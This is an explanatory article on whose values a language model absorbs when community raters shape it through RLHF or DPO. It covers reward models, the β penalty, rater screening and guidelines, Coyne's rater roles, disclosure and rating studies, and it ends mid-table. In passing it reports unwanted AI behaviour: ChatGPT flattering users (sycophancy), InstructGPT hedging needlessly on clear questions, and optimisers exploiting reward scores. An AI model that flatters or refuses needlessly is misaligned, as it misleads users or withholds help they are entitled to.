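# Whose values a language model learns when a local community rates its answers

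## How people's ratings become a model's behaviour

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. After this stage, the model can continue a document well but is poor at answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

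Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to turn people's ratings into a model's behaviour. Raters (also called annotators or labellers) compare answers that a model has written, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer they chose. A developer who wants a model to suit a particular town, language group or congregation might therefore ask people from that group to do the rating. Whether the finished model reflects the group's values depends on every step between the rating and the model's answer.

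There are two kinds of rater. Community raters come from the group the model should serve, which may be defined by place, language, religion or membership. The central team is the developer's staff who write the rating rules and the contractors they hire to apply them. OpenAI relied on a central team to build InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), the company hired 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, trained them for the project and wrote detailed instructions for each task. The two categories can overlap. For example, someone in Nairobi who rates answers for a Kenyan model under a rulebook from California belongs to the community but applies the central team's rules.

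### From a choice to a score

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the message "I'm struggling with a loss" to show how two groups of chatbot users can want different replies. One group prefers a reply that affirms their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength..."), while the other prefers a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time..."). Neither group is making a mistake that better rater training would correct.

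Before anyone rates anything, the developer usually fine-tunes the pretrained model on example questions with good answers, so that its replies take the form of answers. The developer then gives the model a prompt, such as the message about a loss, and has it write two or more candidate answers. A rater picks the best one. This choice is relative, since the candidates may all be good or all be poor. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's developer used roughly 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning and collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts.

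No group of raters can read every answer a model will ever write, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. The standard link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

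P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded choice, so a confident wrong prediction receives a large penalty.

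If, for example, 70% of raters pick the religious reply over the secular one, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 points in the religious reply's favour. The formula has one score per answer and no term for who did the rating. A hundred people with firm views who split 70 to 30 therefore produce the same gap as a hundred undecided people who each pick the religious reply seven times in ten. The strength of raters' preferences can also be lost. Lambert notes that in its early RLHF work Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale but reduced the mark to a win or loss before training the reward model.

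### From a score to behaviour

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to run freely, this process goes wrong. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters saw, and an unchecked optimiser tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how much two probability distributions differ, and multiply it by a number, β. The model that does best on this combined objective has an exact form:

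new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one multiplies, then rescales so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. A large β shrinks the effect of the scores and keeps the model close to where it started. A small β gives the scores more force. (Some papers write β for the inverse quantity, so that a large value means a stronger push.)

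The choice of β considerably affects how well a model reflects a community's ratings. Suppose the original model gives the grieving user a secular reply nine times out of ten and a religious one otherwise, and that raters favour the religious reply by the same 70 to 30. With β at 10, the ideal trained model gives the religious reply about 11% of the time. The figure is 21% at a β of 1, 77% at 0.25, and above 99% at 0.1. Depending on the β the developer chooses, the same ratings can leave the model mostly secular despite a clear majority preferring religious replies, or almost eliminate secular replies. The share of religious replies would match the share of raters who preferred them only at a β of about 0.28. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the direction of the effect is the same.

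The multiplication also means that an answer the original model almost never writes needs a very large score to become likely. In practice, such an answer may never appear during training for the reward model to score.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to reach the same target without a separate reward model. If a trained model is the ideal one for some set of scores, each reply's score equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The rater's choice can then be expressed using only the two language models' probabilities, and the developer can adjust the new model directly until the recorded choices become likely.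 Each time a rater prefers the religious reply, training raises its probability relative to the secular one, measured against the original model. This method, DPO, is simpler to run than reinforcement learning and very common, although Lambert reports that it performs slightly worse in several comparisons. For the question of whose values get through, the two methods start from the same ratings and use the same β.

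RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that AI feedback (ratings given by a model, usually under written principles) has replaced some human ratings.

### Leanings from before the first rating

The original model appears in the target formula, so its leanings survive to the extent that β preserves them. Pretraining can also influence the result less obviously, through the reward model. Developers build this model from a pretrained language model too, so although it is meant to represent the raters, it may have leanings that did not come from them.

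Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as replies to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words of individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words of relationship, such as "love" and "friends", higher. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, yet the top answers were variants of "Freedom" for the Llama-based one and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

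To isolate the cause, they then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Llama and Gemma came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, stayed apart from both. That is a lot for a local community to rate, given that the dataset Zhang and colleagues collected, which they describe as the largest multilingual one of its kind, holds 233,319 comparisons from five countries combined. The training experiments used small models, one-word answers and a single contrast between values, so 100,000 is not a general threshold. However, the difference between Llama and Gemma also appeared in much larger models, where it tended to grow with size.

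Fine-tuning on example answers also changes the stances a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to models at many points in their training and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, hardly moved towards neutrality and became 15 points more likely to support immigration. They conclude that training on preferences afterwards changed these stances much less, although one algorithm still raised support on climate change by 27 points.

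Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak effect of ratings to the standard preference dataset they used, not to how late in training the ratings come. The winning and losing answers in that dataset expressed nearly the same values, so the choice between them carried little information about values. When the researchers constructed pairs that did differ in values, preference training reshaped the model's stances. A community's ratings can therefore change a model if they are about something on which the community and the model differ.

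### Where values can enter

Raters are one of several sources of a model's values, and the developer influences most of the others. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explains that designers have to decide whom to select, what to tell them, how to check their work and how to combine their answers. All of these decisions affect the reply to the grieving user. Raters recruited through a parish make different choices from raters recruited through a university in the same town. An instruction never to assume a user's religion determines which reply raters should prefer before they read any. If the developer drops raters who too often disagree with answers prepared by its own staff, it may lose those whose values differ most from the staff's.

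Raters are also limited to the candidate answers the model offers. If both replies are secular, a devout rater can only choose between them, and the data will record a preference for one secular wording over another. An aggregation rule then combines several raters' judgements into one training signal. If 30% of raters preferred a secular reply over a religious one, the rule determines whether their preference affects that signal.

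The developer then decides who will use the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model has to generalise from the answers, prompts and raters in the sample to unrated answers and prompts, and to a wider population of users. Ratings from one congregation may represent that congregation very well, but if the developer releases the resulting model to the whole country, a religious reply that comforted its first users will also reach people who find it presumptuous.

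### What a rating expresses

It is easy to slide from "the raters chose this answer" to "these are the raters' values". Three different things can lie behind a choice. A preference is a matter of which answer the rater would rather have. A judgement is a claim that an answer meets some standard, for instance that it is harmful, or true, or that most people in the town would find it offensive; a judgement can be wrong, and a rater can make one about standards she does not share. A value is a more lasting commitment, such as piety or personal independence, which shows itself across many preferences and judgements. (In reinforcement learning "value" also has a technical sense, an estimate of future reward, which has nothing to do with ethics.)

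A rater who picks the religious reply may be devout, may be an atheist who judges that most people in her town would want it, or may simply find it warmer than the other reply. Her choice is recorded the same way in each case, but how training on it generalises depends on which features the reward model picks up. The wording of the task influences whether raters give their own preference or their judgement of what others would want. Coyne observes that asking which answer someone prefers need not call for evidence about anything, whereas asking whether most people would find an answer offensive calls for a report on other people's views.

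Raters may sometimes choose between answers without having a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They accept that raters often have real preferences when one answer is plainly better, and worry more about contested moral questions. They looked for inconsistent raters in two existing datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter may remove noise, but it also changes whose ratings count.

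Consistency is a limited test, because raters can each be consistent while interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues write that "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Those three raters could have the same religious beliefs and still disagree about which reply to a person in mourning is more helpful.

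## Who recruits the raters and what they are told to do

When raters understand "helpful" in different ways, a developer can reasonably tell them which meaning to use. But this can also bring a central team's values into the ratings, even when every rater comes from the community the model should serve. The team writes guidelines, tests applicants on questions it has already answered, and drops people whose answers differ too much from its own. The raters who remain may therefore apply the team's standard instead of their community's.

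### Guidelines and answer keys

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The contractors came from many countries. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Even so, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They thought the model also learned the raters' own preferences, but that these had been influenced by the instructions, by being paid and by who the employer was.

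When OpenAI collected training data, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed the order for most tasks. A contractor could therefore prefer a useful but risky answer during training and reject it during evaluation, even if her own views stayed the same. For borderline cases in the evaluations, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Someone who would welcome a prayer from a neighbour might not want one from a customer assistant, so this instruction could favour a secular reply to a grieving user even though it doesn't mention religion.

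Some instructions to raters seem to have affected the finished model's behaviour. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty, and the reward model had learned to do the same.

Developers also teach raters by example. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues gave the contracting firm Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons of their own.

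Developers can also test applicants by comparing their answers with the developers' own. For InstructGPT, the researchers marked a set of texts as sensitive or not, ranked candidate answers to a set of prompts, and measured how often applicants agreed with them. They looked for about 75% agreement on both tasks but treated this as a soft limit and made the final choice subjectively. They also scored applicants' replies to sensitive prompts out of seven and asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. They relied on this last question because, for legal reasons, they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria. A developer who wants to recruit raters by religion or ethnicity could face the same obstacle.

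OpenAI was not unusual in screening raters for agreement with experts. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists this as one of two standard screening criteria, along with agreement among the raters themselves. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of the public documentation for six families of models, reports that Meta tested whether the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2 agreed with the company's guidelines on sensitive topics.

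### How a pass mark changes the pool

An invented example shows how strongly a test like this can favor applicants who agree with the designers. Half of the applicants from a town agree with the designers on 80% of items, the other half agree on 60%, and applicants must match the designers on at least 15 of 20 test questions to become raters. About 80% of the first group pass, but only about 13% of the second, so the first group makes up about 86% of the raters. A longer test separates the groups more sharply. With a pass mark of 75 out of 100, about 91% of the first group would pass and only about one in a thousand of the second.

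Suppose that 30% of the first half prefer the religious reply to the grieving user, compared with 90% of the second, and that within each half this preference doesn't affect who passes. Then 60% of all applicants prefer the religious reply, but only about 38% of those who pass the 20-question test do. Every rater still comes from the town, but most of them prefer the secular reply, so the reward model will learn to score it higher.

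This calculation does not describe InstructGPT's pool, because OpenAI's limit was soft and it weighed several criteria together. Its screening also did not produce raters who thought alike. The contractors who passed agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% for a separate, unscreened group from the same vendors. Raters can lean towards the designers on average and still disagree about particular answers.

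A test like this improves the data if the applicants it rejects are careless, but a score alone cannot show whether an applicant was careless or has different values. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements, and the rest reflected ambiguity in the task or real differences between people. These figures describe examples rather than raters, so they do not show how many rejected applicants are careless, but they make it unsafe to assume that most are.

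### Anthropic's unfiltered raters

Anthropic took a different approach in its 2022 RLHF research. Coyne quotes its researchers, who mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They did not filter workers by agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return on their spending as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

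This left more room for the raters' own values, but the raters were not a cross-section of any community. Chalkidis reports that all of them lived in the United States, 68% were white, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic recruited most of them from experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, starting with the most prolific. The researchers also kept a chat channel open to discuss hard cases. Coyne thinks this made the raters' judgement less independent of the researchers' own, though he allows that it may have been necessary in practice.

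OpenAI's raters were more international than Anthropic's but had less freedom in how they judged answers. A developer that wants a model to learn a community's values must recruit people who hold them and let those people apply their values when they rate answers.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Which of these approaches is better depends on what the developer wants raters to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

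In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. A good rater answers as the designers would, and they can overrule her whenever they think she is wrong.

In the *evidence* role, raters give the designers information they lack. This may be a plain fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a fact about other people, such as what a community finds offensive. Designers can disagree with a rater in this role, but it would be irrational to ignore her.

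In the *authority* role, raters have some right to decide. Their choice gives the designers a reason to change the model even if the designers disagree with it and learn nothing from it. A lone rater has no such right. Coyne suggests that a group could acquire it if the developer chose its members at random, or to represent the population, and agreed to treat their decisions as binding. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature", though whether raters can really represent a community is a further question. Unlike the evidence role, the authority role depends on who the raters are rather than what they know.

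Each role calls for a different rating process. Coyne divides the evidence role in two here, because facts and community views need different treatment.

| Role | Selection | Typical question | Validation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would; drop those who diverge too much | Which answer best fits company policy? | The designers' approved answers, or agreement among raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
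| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people here find this offensive? | Neither approved answers nor agreement among raters | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the model be able to write this? | Neither approved answers nor agreement among raters | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

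Ordinary practice is most likely to go wrong in the validation column. If the designers want to know what a town thinks, and the town is split 70 to 30, accurate ratings will show the same split. Developers often treat low agreement among raters as a sign of bad data, which it may well be when the question is a matter of fact. But a developer who retrains or replaces the town's raters until they agree will get a less accurate picture of the town.

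Coyne argues that a developer cannot combine extension with authority. Raters have authority only if they are independent of the designers, and they lose that independence when the designers choose them because they agree, calibrate them with worked examples, or overrule them when they deviate. The designers may then believe they are consulting the public when they can only get back the answers they already had.

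Evidence and authority can also work together, as they do in a jury. People accept its verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the court chose the jurors at random. Extension can include evidence when the designers want to follow someone else's standard. If the Nairobi rater's job under the California rulebook is to apply the company's idea of offensiveness, the company is right to check her answers against its own. But if her job is to mark whatever most people in Nairobi would find offensive, she knows more about this than the people who wrote the rulebook, and a test based on their answers would remove the raters who know Nairobi best.

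Many instructions do not make clear which role the rater is meant to play. OpenAI asked its contractors to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, her own understanding of the words or her community's standards. Raters will interpret it differently, and the reward model will learn from the mixture. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

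Coyne uses *misattribution* to mean a mismatch between how a developer describes or justifies its rating process and how the process works. The term also covers public accounts that contradict themselves. Suppose a company announces that the people of a town decided how its model talks about religion, but it kept only the applicants whose answers matched its own. If the model then offends people, the company can blame the town, although the company made the important decisions. Coyne compares this to what other philosophers have called "agency laundering", in which an organisation appears to hand over responsibility that it has kept. OpenAI largely avoided this fault with InstructGPT, since its researchers said openly that the preferences were their own. Extension is dishonest only when a developer presents it as one of the other roles.

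### Choosing a role

Coyne advises choosing among the roles by first considering what kind of standard applies to the question. If the answer is right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes, raters should usually give evidence about it. If a community's beliefs determine the answer, as with whether an expression is offensive, raters should give evidence about those beliefs. If reasonable people continue to disagree and no standard settles the matter, the raters' role should be extension or authority rather than evidence.

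A company owns its model and has a reputation to protect, which favours extension, especially for style. Extension also keeps responsibility with the developer, so someone is answerable when the model causes harm. But it leaves decisions that affect everyone to a few unelected people. For high-impact decisions, Coyne thinks democratic legitimacy favours authority.

In his examples, the developer can decide for itself whether a model should sound excited or neutral, but it needs evidence of community standards to decide whether the model may repeat offensive words from a popular song. He treats the choice between saying who won the 2020 US presidential election and declining to answer as a matter for authority. The election has a factual answer, but refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

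A single conversation can raise several kinds of question, so Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for each, with different raters and instructions. For the reply to the grieving user, a developer might ask people who know the scriptures whether a quotation is accurate, ask a sample of townspeople whether an unprompted religious reply is presumptuous, and decide on the tone without raters. This costs more than collecting one overall preference. The developer must also decide how much each set of ratings counts when they conflict, a problem Coyne acknowledges he has not resolved. He says that every method of training on ratings involves some such weighting, and that a developer can ask which of the three roles should settle it.

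Someone has to decide whether "harmful" is a matter of fact, local standards or reasonable disagreement before anyone can choose suitable raters. In practice the developer decides this. A company that gives community raters real authority over some questions still chooses those questions itself, unless it hands over that decision as well.

### What developers now disclose

It has become harder to tell which role the raters of a leading model have. Chalkidis checked the documentation of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen against ten questions, covering releases up to August 2025, and graded the answers from 0 to 4. Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama came with detailed information. He found nothing from OpenAI after InstructGPT about how it hired or prepared its raters. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude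 4, outside platforms manage the data workers, who do tasks such as selecting preferred answers. He found no information about who these workers were.

Chalkidis considers several explanations besides commercial secrecy for the lack of reporting about raters. Companies now focus on reasoning and other new abilities, may have little new to report about human ratings, and use more AI feedback. Whatever the reason, he calls this lack of reporting "labor obfuscation" because it hides how much the models depend on human work. It also prevents a community from checking for misattribution. If a company says that local people helped train its model, outsiders cannot find out whether those people had to pass a test of agreement with the company.

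*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, reported that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating and criticising the replies. Leaked internal documents showed them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them) and to avoid presenting itself as human. OpenAI had already chosen both aims, so on these points the contractors were applying OpenAI's judgement. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

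A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on other projects for OpenAI, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors review the work of others and check, among other things, for text written with AI. They are instructed not to tell a colleague why they suspect her, in case she learns to hide her use of AI. Suspicious signs include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. The reviewers themselves may not use AI either, including Grammarly, a writing assistant, and AI translation. This ban is probably hardest on people who work in a second language, as many raters from outside the English-speaking world would have to.

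Developers have a good reason to forbid raters from using AI. If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better, the developer records the chatbot's preference as hers. Two of Cox's three sources on these projects said that people had lost their work for using AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These few anonymous accounts do not show how common either practice is, but they do show that a local person's rating may not reflect her values at all.

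### Working conditions

Working conditions may also affect what raters choose. The little evidence developers have published is favourable. In Ouyang and colleagues' survey, about nine in ten of the 19 respondents agreed that OpenAI had paid them fairly, though about a third found the work repetitive. But the survey was voluntary, covered about half of a small team that was in close contact with the researchers, and dates from 2022. Since 2023, as Chalkidis notes, journalists have reported that companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries, but the companies do not acknowledge this in their technical documents.

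Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could shift raters' preferences in a consistent direction. Reward models usually treat each rating as a noisy sample of one stable preference. If preferences depend on the rater's state, the training data instead contain an average over states:

recorded preference for a over b = sum over states of (share of ratings made in that state × preference for a over b in that state)

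Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that rested raters choose the warmer of two replies 60% of the time and strained raters choose it 75% of the time. If raters make 40% of their judgements under strain, the recorded preference is 66%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 60%. Checking how often raters agree would not reveal the problem either, because strain that pushes everyone in the same direction can increase agreement.

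Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with predictions and a plan for testing them. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers. If they are right, a developer that recruits local raters but gives them exhausting work would have trouble separating the community's preferences from the effects of the job.

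### When a model does the rating

AI feedback removes many of these difficulties by replacing the human rater with a model. In Anthropic's version, introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI, people write the principles for the rating model, and Anthropic calls these principles a constitution. Early studies that Coyne cites found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback, or better, and cost much less. According to Chalkidis, Meta reported that models had generated most of Llama 3's training data.

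Anthropic presented the change as more open. In its documentation for Claude 2, it contrasted the "explicit values" of a constitution with values that human feedback determines implicitly. Anthropic's early constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included principles that encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, is a public document on how its models should behave. The company revised it in October 2026.

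Moving from general instructions to constitutional principles shifts influence from a local community's raters back to the people who write the rules. Coyne observes that an instruction such as "avoid harmfulness" is so general that it contains almost none of the designers' preferences, so raters have to decide what counts as harmful. Constitutional principles are more specific, so the people who write them make more of these decisions in advance. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI's 2022 instructions already included long definitions and rules for trade-offs. But those instructions also told raters to use their best judgement, so raters still decided what the rules left open.

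When a model rates answers under a constitution, it fills gaps in the principles with what it absorbed in pretraining. Coyne treats this material as a kind of evidence about what the words of a principle mean and how people apply them, though it may reflect a community's standards, independent moral reasoning or a mixture. Suppose a principle asks for sensitivity to a grieving user's beliefs. A rater from the user's town knows what people there normally say after a death, while the rating model has only associations formed from a very large body of text, most of it unrelated to the town. The town could recover some influence by helping to write the principles, and a few developers have tried writing principles with members of the public.

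A community can read a published constitution and object to it, which it could not do with the internal guidelines that Cox obtained. But the community cannot tell from a principle alone how the rating model applied that principle to any particular pair of answers.

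## How far a change of raters changes the trained model

Recruiting raters from the right community and letting them apply their own standards may not change the finished model. These raters have to rate the same answers differently from the raters the developer would otherwise have used, and the difference has to remain after training, where the developer's choice of β can shrink or magnify it. Researchers know much more about how groups' ratings differ than about how the resulting models differ.

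### Whether groups rate the same answers differently

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States, from several age and ethnic groups, to rate the safety of the same 350 conversations. In each one, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets. A companion set covered 990 conversations, with 173 raters from the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the companion set, includes one of its milder examples, in which a person says that they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters might disagree about whether this reply is considerate or manipulative.

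In the smaller set, Aroyo and colleagues also compared the raters with in-house safety experts, who write the rating guidelines. The experts' label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The majority rule may explain part of the gap, because it labels a conversation safe even if 45% of raters found it unsafe. Still, replacing a central team with members of the public would change many labels, whichever members the developer chose. Differences among demographic groups were less clear. Some characteristics mattered more than others, and which ethnic group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure.

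*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covered more countries and was not limited to safety. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants opened each conversation with a message, received replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made a reply good, and asked them to spend most of their conversations on personal values or controversial subjects.

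The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this movement may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. The subject of conversation also affected the rankings, and people from different places raise different subjects. But Kirk and colleagues also found that participants who had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed over which replies they preferred.

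Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited the rest of the population less well. Models chosen by panels of 100 white Americans pleased the US population slightly more on average than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer. Because the panels chose among finished models, PRISM cannot show how much a model would change if they had trained it.

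Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings and trained models on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. A small open model with no safety filter wrote the replies in response to prompts about gender. One prompt asked, in crude terms, why women are so annoying. The model replied that women are "a blessing and a gift to humanity" and praised them as caring and nurturing. A rater could reasonably call that reply kind, stereotyped or both. When raters called a reply emotionally aware, they also called it stereotyped about a third of the time.

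Men rated replies as less toxic and less stereotyped than women did. Conservative participants rated replies as more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants on both qualities. The abstract describes men's toxicity ratings as 18% lower and Black participants' ratings of emotional awareness as 44% higher. These figures are odds ratios, so the differences in probability are smaller. If a woman had an even chance of calling a reply toxic, a comparable man's chance would be about 45%. If a White participant had an even chance of agreeing that a reply was emotionally aware, a comparable Black participant's chance would be about 59%.

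The geographical comparison, the closest to one between local communities, found no significant difference between Americans and Germans on any of the five qualities. Place could still matter, since both countries are rich and Western, and the German participants read translations of English prompts and replies.

### Members and outsiders

More recent studies have compared group members with outsiders on material that concerns the group. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) collected 9,587 judgements of posts from six Reddit forums, including forums for veterans, mothers and non-binary people. For each post, members of the relevant group and outsiders judged whether the writer was in distress. Members matched their own group's overall verdict somewhat more often than outsiders did, with an odds ratio of 1.18. If outsiders matched it 70% of the time, members would match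 it about 73% of the time.

Even this modest gap may not come from membership alone. Aquilina and colleagues told members which forum the posts came from and asked any who were unfamiliar with it to browse it for a few minutes, while outsiders saw only the text. A developer could give outsiders the same background without recruiting new raters.

Outsiders err in different directions. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna et al., 2025) compared members' and outsiders' ratings of potentially toxic content. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Making all outsiders' ratings a little stricter therefore would not correct them. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports similarly mixed differences for tweets in African American English. Members of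 the community marked more emotion in general, but outsiders saw more disgust in tweets with a lot of dialect.

Asking outsiders to predict a group's judgements instead of giving their own does not fully solve the problem. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people made larger errors when they predicted the judgements of the opposite sex, especially when women predicted men's. A language model's errors were more even across the two groups.

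The gap between members' and outsiders' ratings can also be small compared with the gap between people's ratings and a model's. When a community saw little or no distress in a post, the open-weight models that Aquilina and colleagues tested matched its rating only 31–44% of the time, mostly because they overestimated distress. Outsiders overestimated and underestimated it about equally often. Training one of these models on ratings from either group could therefore improve it.

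### One model for each group

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on different groups' ratings. They compared women with men on toxicity, and liberals with conservatives and White with Black participants on emotional awareness. They chose these pairs because the groups had already rated those qualities differently, so the experiment measures how much of a known difference carries over to the trained models. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers used DPO, with the higher-rated reply as the winner and the lower-rated one as the loser, and repeated each comparison on seven open models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each reply as emotionally aware (1) or not (0).

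Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Averaged over the seven base models, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Each difference means that about five more replies in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant.

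Ali and colleagues found no significant spill-over from one quality to the other. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were about as emotionally aware as those trained on men's. If the ratings had passed on a group's general outlook, other behaviour might have shifted too. However, the researchers checked only two qualities and could have missed a small spill-over.

The same experiment allows a comparison between the effects of changing the raters and changing technical choices. Every figure below is a difference on the same toxicity scale, and a negative number means less toxic replies.

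| Change in the training data | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point scale | −0.044 |
| Every rating kept, instead of the average for each reply | −0.013 |
| Every rating kept, instead of the majority vote | −0.084 |
| Every rating kept, instead of only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.203 |

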